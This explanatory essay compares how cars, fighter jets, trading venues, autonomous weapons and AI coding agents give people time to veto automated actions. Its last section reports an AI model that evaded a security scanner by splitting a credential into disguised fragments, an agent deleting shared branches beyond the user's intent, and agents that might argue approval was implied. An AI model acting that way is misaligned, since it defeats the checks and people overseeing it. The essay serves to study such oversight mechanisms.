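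The margin also has to allow for errors in the map, the aircraft's estimated position and the predicted recovery. This is easier over fixed terrain than on a street, where a pedestrian may change direction.

Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that the F-16 project performed more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in testing. Engineers later adjusted the predictions, recovery manoeuvres and height margins to protect the aircraft in more situations and reduce nuisance activations. In November 2024, the *Auto GCAS* page of Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, credited the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. These saves are good evidence that last-moment recovery works in service, but the count doesn't show how often the system failed to prevent a crash or intervened needlessly.

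When Niedober and colleagues compared test pilots' and engineers' views on how much automation they would accept, 65 per cent of the pilots chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. This is one step beyond giving the person a set time to veto the computer's action.

### Braking when the driver could still steer away

A car's emergency brake faces a problem that Auto-GCAS largely avoids, because its driver may still have an escape that the brake doesn't use. At high speed, a driver can often steer around an obstacle after it is too late to stop. Braking at rate *a* can prevent the crash only if it begins at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds ahead. Moving sideways by a distance *w* at constant lateral acceleration *a*<sub>y</sub> takes

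$$t_{\text{steer}} = \sqrt{\frac{2w}{a_y}},$$

which does not depend on speed. The table assumes braking at 8 m/s² and a two-metre sideways move at 5 m/s².

| Speed towards a stationary obstacle | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

At 30 km/h, an automatic braking system can still stop the car if it waits until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. At 80 km/h, it has to brake half a second before that point, so it may interrupt a driver who is about to change lanes. If it waits until that point, 0.9 seconds before impact, and the driver does nothing, the car hits the obstacle at about 48 km/h. A designer who always gives priority to steering therefore accepts severe crashes when drivers are distracted.

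Production systems try to reduce this conflict by warning the driver first and watching for a response. The Volvo system in the Tempe car brakes if the driver does not brake or steer away after the warning. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires the same sequence in new light vehicles, which must warn of an imminent collision and brake automatically if the driver does not. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). They must also brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph when about to hit a vehicle, and up to 45 mph when about to hit a pedestrian.

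Carmakers object that the rule would make cars brake unpredictably. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that their trade association has sued to block the rule, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology. The association has an interest in a weaker rule, but its complaint is plausible at high speeds, where the system can avoid a crash by braking only if it acts while the driver still has time to steer clear.

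On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for mandatory automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. In the agency's preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA has also invited evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

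There is evidence of false activations. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes an investigation into 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked automatically with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. The investigation began in May 2023 and was still open in November 2026. Truck drivers have also blamed false activations on overpass shadows and guardrails on bends. The complaints do not show how often false activations occur per mile, and a heavy truck's behaviour is a poor guide to a car's.

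Postponing the rule also gives up some of its safety benefit. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year once in force. Some of that benefit remains during the delay, since manufacturers can improve their systems before the deadline and nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking. To decide whether a later trigger is worthwhile, the agency would need to compare, at each speed, the crashes it allows with the needless braking it prevents.

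### When waiting is defensible

Volvo's system and Uber's both gave a person about one second to act. In the simulation, Volvo's warning came 1.1 seconds before hard automatic braking. Uber's software waited one second without warning the person, then planned only a gradual slowdown. The differences in warning and braking matter much more than the 0.1-second difference in delay.

Delaying automatic action to let a person act is defensible if the person is alert, has been warned, and can do something useful before the delay ends. Uber's operator met none of these conditions. She began steering about a second after she looked up, so the whole delay would have been barely enough for her first movement. Even when a car alerts drivers to take over, they often need more than a second to do so.

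The machine must also act before it is too late to prevent or reduce the harm. Auto-GCAS can save an unconscious pilot because its last-moment recovery doesn't depend on the pilot. A designer should therefore first work out the latest time the machine can start to act and still be effective, allowing for the time its brakes or controls need to build up force. The person has only the time before that to act.

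If the machine has not yet confirmed that a hazard is real, it can brake gently while it checks. In Tempe, braking at 3 m/s² during the one-second wait and then at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 32 mph, under the same assumptions as before. If the alarm had been false, the car would have slowed by about 7 mph.

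## Pausing automated trading so that people can respond

Someone supervising a trading program has far less time for each decision than a driver, who may have a second or two to act before an emergency brake does. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at very high speed, traded more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds. A supervisor who took one second to check each contract would have needed seven and a half hours.

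Exchanges therefore let programs trade without human approval of each order, then pause trading for everyone when prices move too far. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, lists three problems that such pauses address: obviously mistaken orders, large aggressive orders, and feedback loops in which a big price movement sets off trades that extend it.

Some exchanges also delay every order slightly, but they do this to remove the advantage of faster machines. The US stock exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds so that it can update its own prices before a faster trader exploits an old one. This delay is too short to help human supervisors, because a person needs about a fifth of a second, more than 500 times as long, just to react to a light.

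### Price bands and halts in the United States

US exchanges may not execute trades in a share outside a band around its recent price. The band is centred on a reference price, which follows the average price over the last five minutes but changes only when that average has moved by at least 1 per cent (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, the band for a share above $3 is 5 per cent either way in Tier 1, which covers large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 per cent in Tier 2, which covers the rest. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

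Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $25.00, so its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. Under the LULD Plan (short for Limit Up-Limit Down), a sudden fall leads to a halt in four steps:

1. Heavy selling pushes the lowest price at which anyone offers the share down to $23.75, and the share enters a "limit state".
2. Trading can continue within the band for up to 15 seconds. The limit state ends if buyers take everything on offer at $23.75 or the sellers cancel.
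3. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute trading pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.
4. The exchange reopens the share with an auction. If the auction price is $23.50, the new band runs from about $22.33 to $24.68.

Fifteen seconds is long enough for programs to send new orders, but not for a person to find out why the price fell. A person has a better chance of finding out in five minutes.

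The band limits how fast a price can move, but not how far. A share that lost 4 per cent every five minutes would fall 39 per cent in an hour without triggering a pause, because the reference price would follow it down and the share would stay inside a 5 per cent band.

A separate rule, called a circuit breaker, halts trading across the whole market when the S&P 500 share index falls far enough below the previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the thresholds.

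| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 per cent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index. The index fell by about 9 per cent in the flash crash, so it did not trigger a halt. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes a consensus after the crash that a halt would have been better, and the exchanges lowered the thresholds.

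### Controls inside trading firms

A market halt stops trading for everyone, even if only one firm's program has gone wrong, so regulators also require firms to control their own programs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if their price or size looks mistaken. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require similar checks and a "kill" function that lets a firm immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. They also require staff to monitor trading in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds.

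People set the limit on each order in advance, so it works at the program's speed, but the kill function depends on someone noticing the problem and knowing what to switch off. On 1 August 2012, staff at the US broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to do so. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and old code there began sending unintended orders. The firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

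### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the flash crash together. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had entered some orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

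High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. The resales raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. With a target of 9 per cent of trading volume, it would sell 9,000 contracts in a minute when 100,000 were traded and 18,000 when 200,000 were traded, even if the extra trades brought in no new buyers.

The E-mini price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes and then by another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. By then, the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

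### Whether people used the five seconds

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said that the pause let participants enter, change or cancel orders, and that this ultimately led to the market's recovery. The official report also says that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. But neither account separates orders that people placed from orders that programs placed.

People probably contributed little. In the driving studies described earlier, people took nearly three seconds on average to take over a car, and a trader would also have needed to work out why the price was falling. The mutual fund company could have helped most by stopping its program, but the program kept selling until about 2:51.

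The pause can't have slowed that program much either. At a steady rate of trading, five seconds without trades removes only a twelfth of a minute's volume. The price more likely turned because buyers' programs sent new orders once it stopped moving. The official report suggests that prices had been moving too fast for some buyers to keep up. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one event isn't enough to rule out that the price would have turned anyway.

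People did use the longer pauses that trading firms had built into their own systems. At about 2:45, many programs that normally supply buy and sell orders for shares stopped automatically so that traders and risk managers could assess the market. They checked whether the price data were wrong, how large their losses and positions were, and whether exchanges might later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms then withdrew from trading, while others offered less favourable prices. Some traded by hand but could not follow all their shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

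Each firm may have acted sensibly, but trading on the exchanges continued without them. Sell orders met so few real buyers that some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. By about 3:00, people had checked their data and systems, and most prices had returned to normal.

A firm that pauses its own program protects itself but leaves fewer buyers for everyone else. An exchange that pauses trading in a share stops the sellers too, so people can check their data without the price collapsing while they do. A five-second pause is too short for such checks, though. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

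### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, and the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses. At five minutes each, the pauses add up to at least 106 hours of suspended trading in individual securities. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that more than 80 per cent of the pauses involved exchange-traded products. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of assets but trade like a single share.

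Gerig and Murphy, who worked at the SEC, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused at least once. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds that had lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that had lost the fewest.

One cause was that dealers could not tell what the funds were worth. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the securities that the funds held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. If, for example, 40 per cent of a fund's value is in shares that have not started trading, and those shares may have fallen by anything from zero to 10 per cent, the fund's value is uncertain by 4 per cent. A cautious dealer who bids at the bottom of that range uses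 up most of a 5 per cent band. The delayed openings do not explain everything, since a fund tracking shares listed on Nasdaq, a different exchange, was also extremely volatile.

Wider bands would not have prevented most of the pauses. At the time, the bands were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading, yet 180 of the 231 funds that paused in Gerig and Murphy's main sample first paused in that period. The exchanges have since ended this doubling for some securities. They also proposed, in the 23rd amendment to the LULD Plan, moving almost all exchange-traded products to Tier 1, which would narrow the bands for many funds.

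### The four market-wide halts of March 2020

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent threshold on four days in March 2020.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On each day, exchange staff opened a conference call before the index reached the threshold. The stock exchanges then halted more than 9,000 securities automatically. CME staff had to wait for the announcement on the call and then halt the related futures by hand, which took about a minute. About 4,400 futures and options contracts traded during those delays.

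The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges and other industry bodies and advised by large investment and trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices then became less volatile, although volatility generally fell only to the level usual for that turbulent spring, which was higher than January's.

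*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after markets reopened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found a similar pattern, according to Investment Executive. Selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

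It is hard to tell how much of the recovery the halts caused. The halts follow unusually steep falls, after which the market would probably calm somewhat anyway, and no US shares trade normally during them to provide a comparison. Both programs and people can enter orders during a halt, so better prices afterwards are weak evidence that people judged well.

### Lost trading and hidden prices

A 15-minute halt takes up about 4 per cent of a normal trading day. Such halts are so rare that they do little harm on average, but they seriously hurt anyone who urgently needs to sell. A halt is beneficial overall if it prevents enough trades at badly wrong prices to make up for the useful trades it blocks.

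Price limits can also hide information. Before three of the four halts in 2020, futures had already fallen 5 per cent overnight, the most CME allowed, so their price could not show how much further traders expected shares to fall. On 16 March the index's fall passed 7 per cent one second after the market opened. In October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent. It also began reopening futures five minutes earlier than shares after a market-wide halt, so that share traders can consult a current price.

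### Whether a threshold attracts selling

A threshold for halting trading can in theory speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. If traders expect the market to halt after a 7 per cent fall, anyone who wants to sell has a reason to do so at 6 per cent. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The first US market-wide halt, on 27 October 1997, gives some support to the idea that selling can intensify as a halt approaches. Trading stopped for 30 minutes when the Dow had fallen by 4.5 per cent. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the index reached the second threshold, at about 7 per cent, which closed the market for the day. Many people in the industry thought that the low, closely spaced thresholds and the prospect of early closure might have added to the selling. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited evidence that selling in China had intensified near the 7 per cent threshold that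 closed the market there for the day. It recommended raising the first US threshold to 10 per cent.

The Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020. On 11 March, the index fell by 6.07 per cent but reversed before reaching 7 per cent. After the four halts, it continued to fall by varying amounts but never reached 13 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the path of prices after a halt can't show whether selling sped up beforehand. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time to observe traders approaching the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges tested the idea more directly and, according to Global Trading, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

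The findings may differ because the halts had different consequences. In 1997 and in China, traders risked being unable to sell until the next day if the market reached the second threshold. In March 2020, they faced a 15-minute wait, so they had less reason to rush. An exchange can therefore reduce the risk of a magnet effect by keeping its halts short and its thresholds far apart. A 20 per cent fall still closes the US market for the day, and the Working Group had no data to judge whether traders would rush to sell as the market neared that threshold.

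## Restricting where, when and at what an autonomous weapon may fire

A commander can let an autonomous weapon fire by itself but only at certain targets, in a certain area and for a certain time, much as stock exchanges let trading programs act without approval as long as prices stay inside a band. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon, according to the Pentagon definition quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular ship is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself.

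### Approving each attack or setting bounds in advance

An operator who approves each attack judges a particular target just before the weapon fires, but a commander who sets an autonomous weapon's bounds in advance has to judge a whole class of future attacks. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. The commander therefore relies on information from before the launch, and the bounds help ensure that this information is still correct when the weapon fires.

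Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack air-defence radars in a valley. Reconnaissance that morning found radars there and no civilians nearby. The commander can set four bounds:

- **Target type.** The drone may attack only the source of a particular military radar signal. The commander then doesn't need to know where each radar is. A looser description, such as "large vehicle", would also fit a bus.
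- **Area.** The drone may not leave the valley, because the reconnaissance didn't cover the next one.
- **Duration.** The drone must stop after half an hour, before the morning's information is badly out of date.
- **Number of attacks.** The drone must stop after one strike. A strike changes the scene, since rescuers may arrive or soldiers may surrender, so the commander has to look again before allowing another.

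The time limit can make a large difference. If civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, once every five hours on average, the chance that at least one has entered is about 10 per cent after half an hour and 70 per cent after six hours.

The enemy could still move a radar next to a hospital within the half-hour, and the radar would satisfy all four bounds. A person who can stop the drone may prevent that strike, but only if they can see the hospital and the radio link works. The designer also has to decide what the drone does if the enemy jams the link. A drone that stops is safer for civilians, but the enemy can then easily defeat it by jamming.

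### Why missile defences have automatic modes

A ship under missile attack may have too little time for a person to approve each shot. A missile flying at 680 m/s, about twice the speed of sound, covers 20 km in 29 seconds. If the ship detects it at distance *R*, it flies at speed *v*, and each approval takes time *t*, one operator working through the targets in turn can approve at most

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{R}{v\,t} \right\rfloor$$

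engagements, where the brackets mean rounding down. With *R* = 20 km and *t* = 10 seconds, the answer is two. The third approval would come just after impact.

Even the second approval leaves little room for error. By then the missile is 6.4 km away, and an interceptor flying at 1,000 m/s would meet it 3.8 km from the ship.

Suppose eight such missiles arrive together. Each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the ship can launch one every two seconds. Every missile that gets through hits the ship.

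| Rule | First launch | Missiles engaged | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each engagement | 10 seconds | 2 | 6.4 |
| One approval for the whole group | 10 seconds | 8 | 1.6 |
| Automatic | 2 seconds | 8 | 1.6, or fewer with second shots |

Requiring approval for each engagement reduces the number of interceptions by 4.8. Approving the whole group at once avoids most of that loss, but the last interceptor leaves at 24 seconds and meets its target only 2.2 km away. In automatic mode, the eighth interceptor leaves at 16 seconds, which leaves time to fire again at missiles that survive. The interceptor success rate of 80 per cent is illustrative, because armed forces generally keep the real rates secret.

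Detecting the missiles earlier would reduce the performance lost by requiring approval. If they were detected at 100 km, the operator would have time for 14 approvals. But a ship's radar can't detect a missile below the horizon. For an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, the horizon is about 28 km away, which allows four approvals. A radar on an aircraft could detect missiles further away.

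In automatic mode, the captain decides before the attack, judging that anything approaching the ship at a certain speed and from a certain direction is almost certainly a missile. This judgment is reasonable if the only aircraft nearby are airliners, which fly at less than half that speed, but much riskier if friendly fighters may return along the same path.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

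Early on 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators' screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

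The operators had a veto, but little information that could have told them to use it:

- The Tornado's transponder did not answer, most likely because of a power failure. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two query modes.
- Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. It reached its headquarters by radio through another battery, so the operators could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.
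- Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

The inquiry thought that if the operators had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the system to reclassify it. But if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. A narrower limit on target types would have avoided this dilemma. The system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

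On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation, released in December 2004, concluded that the unit had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was set to fire automatically, but the unit had kept its launchers on standby as a safeguard. When a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired without a separate order. The standby setting gave people control over firing, but they had to remember that making the launchers ready would also release the weapon.

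The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The public summary of its report (2005) describes a largely automatic operating procedure, with operators trained to trust the software. The board thought this suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

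With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a rare error matters. If the system mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would misclassify about four aircraft, compared with nine real missiles. An operator who trusted every missile classification would be wrong almost a third of the time.

The board called for better identification of friendly aircraft, more sharing of radar tracks between units, and more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also said there was too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootings. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootings for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army still did not train operators well enough to supervise the system.

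The board judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements against missiles successful and the ninth probably successful. These results don't show how many missiles Patriot would have stopped under tighter limits.

### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, set out its proposals in *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021). It wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright: those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For all others, it proposes a combination of limits:

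- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, so that a person can exercise judgement about a specific attack;
- on the situations of use, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- on the design of human supervision, so that a person can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

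A ship's missile defence could comply with all four limits. It attacks missiles near the ship for a short period, often far from civilians. A drone that searches a city for armed men would fall under the ban on attacking people, even if it searched a small area or flew only briefly. The Patriot batteries met some of the limits but not the last, because their operators could intervene but didn't know enough to do so well.

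### The US directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" unclear.

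The directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive lets the people using the weapon decide the size of the area and the length of time. Operators must also have clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

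Three senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These defensive systems are exempt only if they target objects, not people, and they must still meet the directive's other requirements.

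In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is misleading if it means that someone approves each attack, because the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon includes systems that, once activated, can attack without further input, although the operator can override them.

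In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the policy updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should be revised to treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets for other weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a drone might count as semi-autonomous because an operator picked its target, even if the operator simply accepted the software's suggestion.

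Whether supervisors can use their power to stop a weapon depends partly on monitoring after deployment, because they can't catch errors in a system that nobody is watching. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, which included weapons and other tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage.

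### The case for speed

Those who think human approval is unworkable can cite the ship, where a rule that let six missiles through to keep a person in charge would sacrifice the crew, including that person. Limits set in advance also leave a human decision in place, because the captain chooses when to activate the system and what it may attack. If the system does harm, investigators can ask whether that choice was reasonable.

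Requiring human approval can be dangerous even when there is plenty of time to give it. An enemy who jams the link to a drone can stop anyone from approving its attacks, and a state that always requires approval may lose to one that doesn't. The White House memorandum claims that competitors already use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

The argument for letting a weapon fire without approval is strongest for missile defence, where delay is deadly and the targets are easy to describe. It is weaker for a drone that searches for hours, because a ten-second wait for approval would do little harm if the link worked, and the commander's information is more likely to be out of date. Jamming is still a good reason to allow some attacks without approval, but it is also a reason to restrict the drone to a small area and a short time, since nobody can recall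 it once the link has failed.

### The case for accepting weaker weapons

The opposing case starts from the laws of war, which already require armed forces to give up some military advantage. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, so someone must be able to notice this and stop the weapon.

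These duties depend on circumstances. A radar in an empty field is a lawful target, but striking one may be unlawful if it would kill too many civilians nearby compared with the military advantage. Even a weapon that recognises radars perfectly may therefore strike one unlawfully. Commanders are also hard to hold responsible for a strike if they cannot foresee where and when it will happen. On this view, the lost performance is acceptable, just as a police force accepts that some suspects will escape because it may not shoot into a crowd.

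The Tornado case weakens any claim that human approval is enough to make force lawful or accurate. It supports the ICRC's demand for predictable weapons and well-informed supervisors. The ICRC does not ask for approval of every attack, so the two sides differ less over missile defence than over weapons that attack people or search widely for targets.

Neither side can calculate the downsides of its preferred rule from public evidence. That would require the rates of wrongful and successful attacks, with and without the limit, in similar conditions. Such data are mostly secret or do not exist. A News notes that public information about weapons now in use does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

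### The UN negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 convention for more than a decade. Their group of governmental experts agreed in a 2023 report that states should, "when necessary", limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These limits are close to the ICRC's, but the report is not binding and lets each state judge when they are necessary.

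Going further has broad support. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October 2026. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A compromise would have allowed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028.

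The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, agreed to neither proposal for treaty negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

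The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", the conference's president said (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty yet specifically limits how long such a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover.

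## Requiring human approval before software acts

An AI agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, far more often than a drone operator would have to approve a strike. Requiring approval then slows the agent to the user's pace, and it protects nobody if the user has stopped reading the requests.

### How an agent asks for permission

The language model inside an agent can't run a command by itself. It can only propose one to the software around it, which manages its tools and permissions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this software the "harness". Prior approval works through the harness:

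1. The model proposes an action, such as deleting a file.
2. The harness checks the action against its rules and runs it at once if they allow it.
3. Otherwise, the harness holds the action and shows it to the user.
4. If the user agrees, the harness runs the action and gives the model the result.
5. If the user refuses, the harness does not run it, and the model must try something else or stop.

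Approval rules usually pause actions that could have effects outside a protected area. Codex, a coding agent made by OpenAI, works in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can use. According to OpenAI, Codex's approval policy can require it to ask before it leaves the sandbox, uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Approving the type saves time, but the user then doesn't see later actions of that type, one of which may be dangerous.

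An agent that asks its user for approval at 1 a.m. may lose eight hours of working time waiting for the user to wake up and answer. Some agents run where there is nobody to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic mode of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that ends the task in such cases after blocking too many actions.

The reviewer may see the agent's explanation as well as the command. The explanation helps if the command is hard to read, but it can also mislead. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the automatic reviewer in Claude Code because the agent might argue, for example, that the user had already implicitly approved the action.

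### Approving the plan, each action or the result

A user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A reviewer could have noticed different things depending on when the agent asked for approval.

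| What the user approves | What the user can notice | What the user can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The agent intends to delete branches on the shared server | The pattern also matches a branch that a colleague needs |
| Each action | The exact command and its target | Several harmless-looking steps add up to something harmful |
| The finished result | Which branches are gone | Nothing in the result, but it is too late to prevent the deletion |

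A reviewer can approve an agent's whole plan in one decision, but the agent may then depart from the plan. Approving each action prevents this only if the reviewer can tell what the action is for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a security scanner blocked a model's attempt to use an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. A reviewer who saw these steps one at a time might have approved them all.

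Approving the finished result suits work that has no effect until someone accepts it, such as a proposed change to a program, but not payments or deletions.

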